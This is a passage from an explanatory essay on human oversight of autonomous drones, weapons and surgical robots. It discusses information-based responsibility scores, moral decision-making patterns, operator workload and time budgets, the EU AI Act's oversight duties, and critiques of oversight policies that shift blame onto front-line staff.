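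Suppose a drone's software recommends a warning in half of all cases, and the operator follows its recommendations 95% of the time, whether they are for or against a warning. The operator then also sends a warning in half of all cases, so H(X) is one bit. An observer who knows the recommendation is unsure only whether the operator followed it. That uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, which gives a score of 0.29.

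| Recommendations the operator follows | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score also depends on how often the machine recommends acting. If the software recommended a warning in only 2% of cases and the operator followed 99% of its recommendations, the score would be about 0.42 instead of 0.08. The operator would send warnings in about 3% of cases, and the software would not have recommended a third of those warnings. An organisation therefore cannot judge an operator's influence from the rate of agreement alone.

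Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary autonomous weapon, assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the weapon is. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility fell below 20%. It made no difference whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless the operator stopped it, because the model doesn't include time. The share was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed about which mistakes were worse. With a weapon three times as good as the operator, strong disagreement raised it from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. This gives some support for having a person decide on moral grounds, since someone who cares more about privacy than the designers did can change the outcome even if the machine is more accurate.

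The score measures how much a person contributed, which can be a lot or a little for good or bad reasons. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 1, the highest possible value, and would deserve much blame. One who approved every recommendation unread would score 0, but if they had time to read them, their lack of contribution is what they did wrong. An operator who checked every case carefully and agreed with an excellent machine 99% of the time would score 0.08. So would one who usually clicked "approve" out of habit and departed from the recommendation by accident 1% of the time.

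The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular accident. Douer and Meyer later proposed two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the machine. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. In the example of the operator who disregards a correct alarm about an armed man, the operator supplied 79% of the information, because the clear view outweighed the alarm. Although the operator contributed most of what led to the bad outcome, they deserve no blame for it, because their decision gets the highest possible rating for reasonableness. Both measures leave out the time a decision takes, so neither would show that an operator with forty drones had been too rushed to weigh the evidence.

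## Changing the team, the job and the rules

When an operator is too rushed to weigh the evidence, the organisation can give part of the moral work to the machine or change the job so that one person can do it. Governments can require such changes by law. Most of these remedies reduce one danger but add another, and researchers have tested only a few.

### Giving the machine part of the moral work

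Van der Waa and colleagues describe three alternatives to the human moral decision maker pattern. Each needs an agent with some moral competence.

| Pattern | The person's task | What the agent must be able to do | Danger it reduces | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported moral decision-making | Watches for moral decisions and makes them | Explain what is morally at stake | Overload | Biased judgement |
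| Coactive moral decision-making | Does other work until called, then decides with the agent | Recognise moral decisions, explain them and help make them | Overload and underload | Slow handovers and unnoticed decisions |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | States their values beforehand | Make moral decisions alone | Overload and underload | Decisions that do not reflect the person's values |

In the supported pattern, the operator no longer follows the drones' ordinary work and watches only for moral trouble. When the operator interrupts a drone, it explains the situation and what is morally at stake. Its software has to pick out the morally important facts but not weigh them. Narrowing the operator's job this way may reduce overload, although moral supervision alone could be just as tiring, and someone with nothing else to watch may grow inattentive. The explanation cannot help the operator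 notice a moral decision, because the drone gives it only after the operator has stepped in. An operator who no longer follows the drones' routes may notice less than before.

The explanation may also unintentionally bias the operator. If the software describes a man as "lingering near a school", the operator may see a threat that "waiting for a bus" would not have suggested. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that this could create a responsibility gap, since the operator formally makes a decision that the software's wording has largely settled. Operators can guard against this by forming their own view before they see the machine's. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which this seemed to help somewhat, though people accepted the system less readily. Forming a view first also takes time, which the operator may not have.

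In the coactive pattern, the person does unrelated work until the agent calls them. For example, a surgeon might be writing letters when a surgical robot reaches a complication. She would take over by remote control while the robot's software explained the situation, ruled out some options or suggested actions that had worked well in the past.

Each handover takes time. In the queueing example, an operator with ten drones makes 19% of decisions too late when each decision takes 90 seconds. If the handover added 30 seconds to each decision, 43% would be late. But a clear explanation might save as much time as it took.

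A decision that the agent fails to recognise is a more serious problem. Ten drones in that example raise 20 moral decisions an hour, so if their software recognised 95% of these, one an hour would pass with nobody watching. Van der Waa and colleagues list responsibility for missed decisions as an advantage of the human moral decision maker pattern, but not of the coactive pattern. They warn that it could widen the responsibility gap because the person relies on the agent for almost everything except the final choice. A hospital that adopted the coactive pattern without changing the surgeon's job description would hold her responsible for decisions that arose while she was writing letters.

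Machines can rule out options quite reliably when there is a known right answer. Sterz and colleagues describe software that proposes a set of labels for each case, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the correct one. If the set has only one label, the software applies it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. But engineers need past cases with known answers to calculate the guarantee, and such cases are rare for moral decisions.

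The autonomous pattern requires a full artificial moral agent. Somebody elicits the person's values, for instance by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, and engineers build the answers into the software. The agent then does the task and makes the moral decisions based on those answers until somebody elicits the person's values again. Investigators can trace each decision back to what the person said, if the questions captured the person's values and the software follows them.

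Even if somebody built such an agent, it might be impossible to elicit people's values adequately, according to van der Waa and colleagues, and it would be hard to know when to ask again. The agent in the triage experiments followed each health professional's answers to four questions, yet none of the professionals felt this gave them control. The pattern could also produce a new kind of scapegoat. If a drone warned an innocent man in a situation nobody had asked about, an inquiry could still blame an operator who had said months earlier that safety mattered more than privacy.

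Van der Waa and colleagues left testing their patterns to future research. The triage and firefighting experiments tested dynamic task allocation, which resembles the coactive pattern, but participants watched the agent and could overrule it at any time. The results therefore do not show how well people would cope if the agent called them away from other work.

### Making the job possible

An organisation that keeps the moral work with the operator can reduce overload by giving them fewer drones. In the queueing example, an operator could supervise six drones if the organisation wanted no more than one decision in ten to be late. The operator would then be busy only 30% of the time, which would bring back the danger of underload. The example assumes perfect alerts, so a real limit would have to come from trials with the actual drones, interface and shifts.

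The organisation can also draw up a time budget, which compares how long a decision takes with how long the operator has. Suppose a drone announces 20 seconds beforehand that it will profile someone. If operators need 5 seconds to notice the announcement, 10 to understand the situation, 8 to decide and 2 to stop the drone, they will be 5 seconds late however careful they are. The organisation could make the announcement earlier, simplify the display or slow the drone down. A slower drone gives the operator more time but may reach the victim of an attack too late.

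The operator must have real power to stop the machine. Sterz and colleagues distinguish this from "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards what the operator does. Even if the button works, operators who have to write a report whenever they overrule the machine, but not when they approve its proposal, may approve it because that is easier to justify. A similar conflict of interest arises if an operator's bonus depends on how many suspects the drones find.

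Operators also need to be able to refuse the role without losing their jobs. Devitt urges military personnel to watch for "environments that 'cook' them" and to report systems that make harm worse. Operators who have the power to stop a system may use it too often if they fear blame.

A tolerable workload does not by itself make people attentive. Sterz and colleagues draw on work psychology research suggesting that jobs motivate people more when they offer variety, autonomy, feedback and a visible purpose. In a badly designed oversight job, people may overrule the machine just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the same field of research, suggests that people are more likely to want to do a job properly if they find it satisfying. Even so, designers may not be able to prevent somebody from misusing the role.

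According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to a system's mistakes can also make them better at spotting mistakes later. This is one of the few remedies researchers have tested, although the benefits vary between studies. Even with training, an operator would still be 5 seconds short in the time budget.

### Deciding in advance

People can make some moral decisions before the task begins. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone that follows a person's instruction, set before a surveillance flight, not to fly low over civilians. A commander can also restrict where people use a machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that an army might allow armed robots on open battlefields but ban them from cities, where the robots are more likely to encounter civilians. They call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain".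 Some systems have no such conditions, which amounts to a ban on using them.

Their trial with eight Dutch soldiers gives some support to advance instructions. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats, and worked with dog-shaped robots to search for victims. Several thought human control was important but should not add to their workload, as having to approve many of the robots' actions would. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues concluded that the next design should require less communication and show where the robots were. The trial collected impressions at an early stage of design and did not test whether advance instructions led to better decisions.

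The soldiers also pointed out that missions rarely go entirely to plan. A rule against flying low protects people's privacy, but it might prevent a drone from detecting that somebody in a crowd is bleeding. The operator then has to notice that the rule does not fit the situation, and has probably had little practice with such cases.

Instructions also change who should be held responsible for a decision. If the drone misses the bleeding person because it followed the rule, the commander who wrote the rule had more control over the result than the operator who watched the drone. The operator may share responsibility if they could see the problem and had the authority to lift the rule.

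By the same reasoning, nobody should bear more responsibility for any decision in the job than their ability and authority allow. For each kind of decision, the organisation can ask whether the operator can notice it, understand it and change the result. If not, it can change the job so that the operator can, or make somebody else responsible. A manager who sets the number of drones should answer for decisions that operators miss because they have too many drones to supervise. If the organisation reduces the operator's responsibility without giving the rest to someone else, it avoids making the operator a scapegoat but leaves a responsibility gap.

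### Interviewing operators before an accident

Devitt proposes a way to find out whether people can do what an organisation holds them responsible for. It extends the critical decision method, an established interview technique for studying how people make decisions at work. She adds questions, which she calls probes, about three aspects of a decision:

- **Agency:** when the person did and did not feel free to apply their own considerations, and what affected this.
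- **Capability:** when they felt that they had the skills, knowledge and ability to decide, and when they stopped feeling so.
- **Responsibility:** when they felt responsible, and how they worked out which person or system was responsible at each point.

She recommends combining the answers with existing tests of situation awareness.

Suppose an organisation rehearses a night shift with forty simulated drones, and one of them warns an innocent man. Afterwards, the operator says they felt responsible throughout the shift. But they stopped feeling capable when three drones needed attention at once, and they did not feel free to refuse the warning because the screen offered no other option. The interview shows, before anyone is hurt, that this operator would probably take the blame for an accident they could not prevent. It also shows that the number of drones and the screen are the first things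 to change.

Another operator might feel capable and free but not responsible, because they assume the software makes the decisions. Devitt calls this moral disengagement and treats moral injury as the opposite extreme. Clearer instructions might help this operator, but they would not help one who already feels responsible and has too many drones.

The probes cover operators' feelings, which can mislead. The health professionals in the triage study mostly felt in control while following advice from laypeople. An organisation would therefore need to compare the interviews with records of what happened, such as how many drones were waiting when the operator pressed the button. Operators may also hide their difficulties from an employer, or worry that a statement like "I felt responsible" will count against them after a real accident. Independent interviewers and a promise of confidentiality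 would reduce this problem. Devitt presents the probes as a proposal and calls for more research on how operators experience responsibility.

She also adapts a workplace safety scorecard that researchers developed for a regulator in New South Wales, Australia, drawing on published research and consultations with experts and employers. It lists risks to look for before and after an organisation introduces AI, such as managers no longer prioritising preventive measures after a six-month trial without an incident, or people using a system for something it was not designed to do. In Devitt's military example of such misuse, soldiers use a tool for spotting civilians to target everyone moving in an area. The scorecard's approach also treats high demands combined with little control as a source of strain, and suggests giving workers more say over the timing, order and speed of their tasks. An operator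 whose drones set the pace has very little say over any of these.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in medicine, recruitment and policing. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Sterz and colleagues examine the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

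- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the role. This comes close to the principle that responsibility should match ability and authority.

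These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others.

Article 14's list does not specify how many systems one person may oversee or how much time they must have. An organisation might therefore train an operator, provide stop buttons for forty drones and claim to have complied. But Sterz and colleagues point out that the article also includes a general requirement that oversight be effective. A court could find this oversight ineffective if the operator cannot reach most of the buttons in time. Technical standards will specify some of the details, but courts will have to decide whether a particular arrangement is good enough.

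Some of the listed abilities are also hard to achieve in practice. In the firefighting study by Verhagen and colleagues, the weakest part of people's control was most often their understanding of the agent, in about 39% of cases. *Don't blame me* suggests that an interface that only lets people approve or ignore a recommendation might satisfy a legal demand for human involvement, but agrees with Sterz and colleagues that pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

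Oversight duties do not settle who has to pay for a harm. If a patient sues a doctor, this usually depends on negligence law, under which a court broadly compares what the doctor did with what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Suppose a surgeon accepts a robot's proposed repair and the patient loses his speech. If a competent colleague would have checked the patient's wishes, the surgeon cannot defend herself by saying that the robot proposed the repair. The same test applies if she rejects a proposal that would have saved him. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital or manufacturer.

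This test can protect a doctor whom a machine called in too late, because it is based on what a competent person could have done in her position. But it also depends partly on what other doctors do. If most surgeons accept the robot's proposals, accepting them may become the legally safer choice, and a surgeon who stops to check a patient's wishes may have to justify the delay. Fear of liability could then strengthen automation bias.

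### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people cannot provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that a person must be free to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining the software's recommendations can lead people to trust wrong ones more, and automation bias persists even after training.

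If oversight does not catch mistakes, a rule that requires it can make a bad system look safe. Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the software. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the software cannot improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence.

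Oversight rules can also shift the blame to front-line staff. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to sell and use such a system.

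The officers were at fault, as Green accepts, because they could have investigated further before arresting anyone. Shifting blame in the same way would be more unfair to an overloaded operator, who might have made no avoidable mistake.

Green would keep people involved rather than let software decide alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency show in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy, that the decision is suitable for it and that people can oversee it as planned. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would do the job. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case, and would have to keep monitoring the results.

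Green's procedure would make leaders answer for the decision to introduce a machine, which naming an operator does not do. But it would take time, and laboratory test results might not hold on a real night shift. Armed forces could hardly publish everything about their drones. Green also designed the procedure for government agencies, not private hospitals or delivery companies. It is a proposal, so its effect on who gets blamed is unknown.

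Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but think it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before establishing what makes it effective. They argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to pay attention, choose an action and carry it out. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight.

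According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible. An operator who lacks any of the three therefore cannot oversee the drones effectively and does not deserve blame for failing to. Sterz and colleagues say this also applies to underload, because a person whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander lacks self-control, which makes the oversight ineffective. Participants in the car-crash experiments were less forgiving of daydreaming drivers.

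The definition is too lenient if applied only to the moment of the accident. Sterz and colleagues count people under the influence of substances as lacking self-control, but an operator who drank before a shift deserves blame for the same reason a drunk driver does.

The four conditions are a good reply to the claim that people cannot oversee machines, because they suggest why oversight fails in some settings and might work in others. They are a weaker reply to Green's concern about blame. A police chief could claim that a detective met all four conditions, and words like "sufficient" leave room to argue about whether this was true. Sterz and colleagues keep the conditions vague on purpose so that they fit different settings, and acknowledge that research still has to establish how factors such as training and workload affect each condition.

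Green's procedure could supply the missing test. Before flying forty drones, a police force would have to show that its operators notice and decide most moral cases in time. If they could not, the force would have to fly fewer drones or none. It could not make up for the missed decisions by naming an operator to answer for them.
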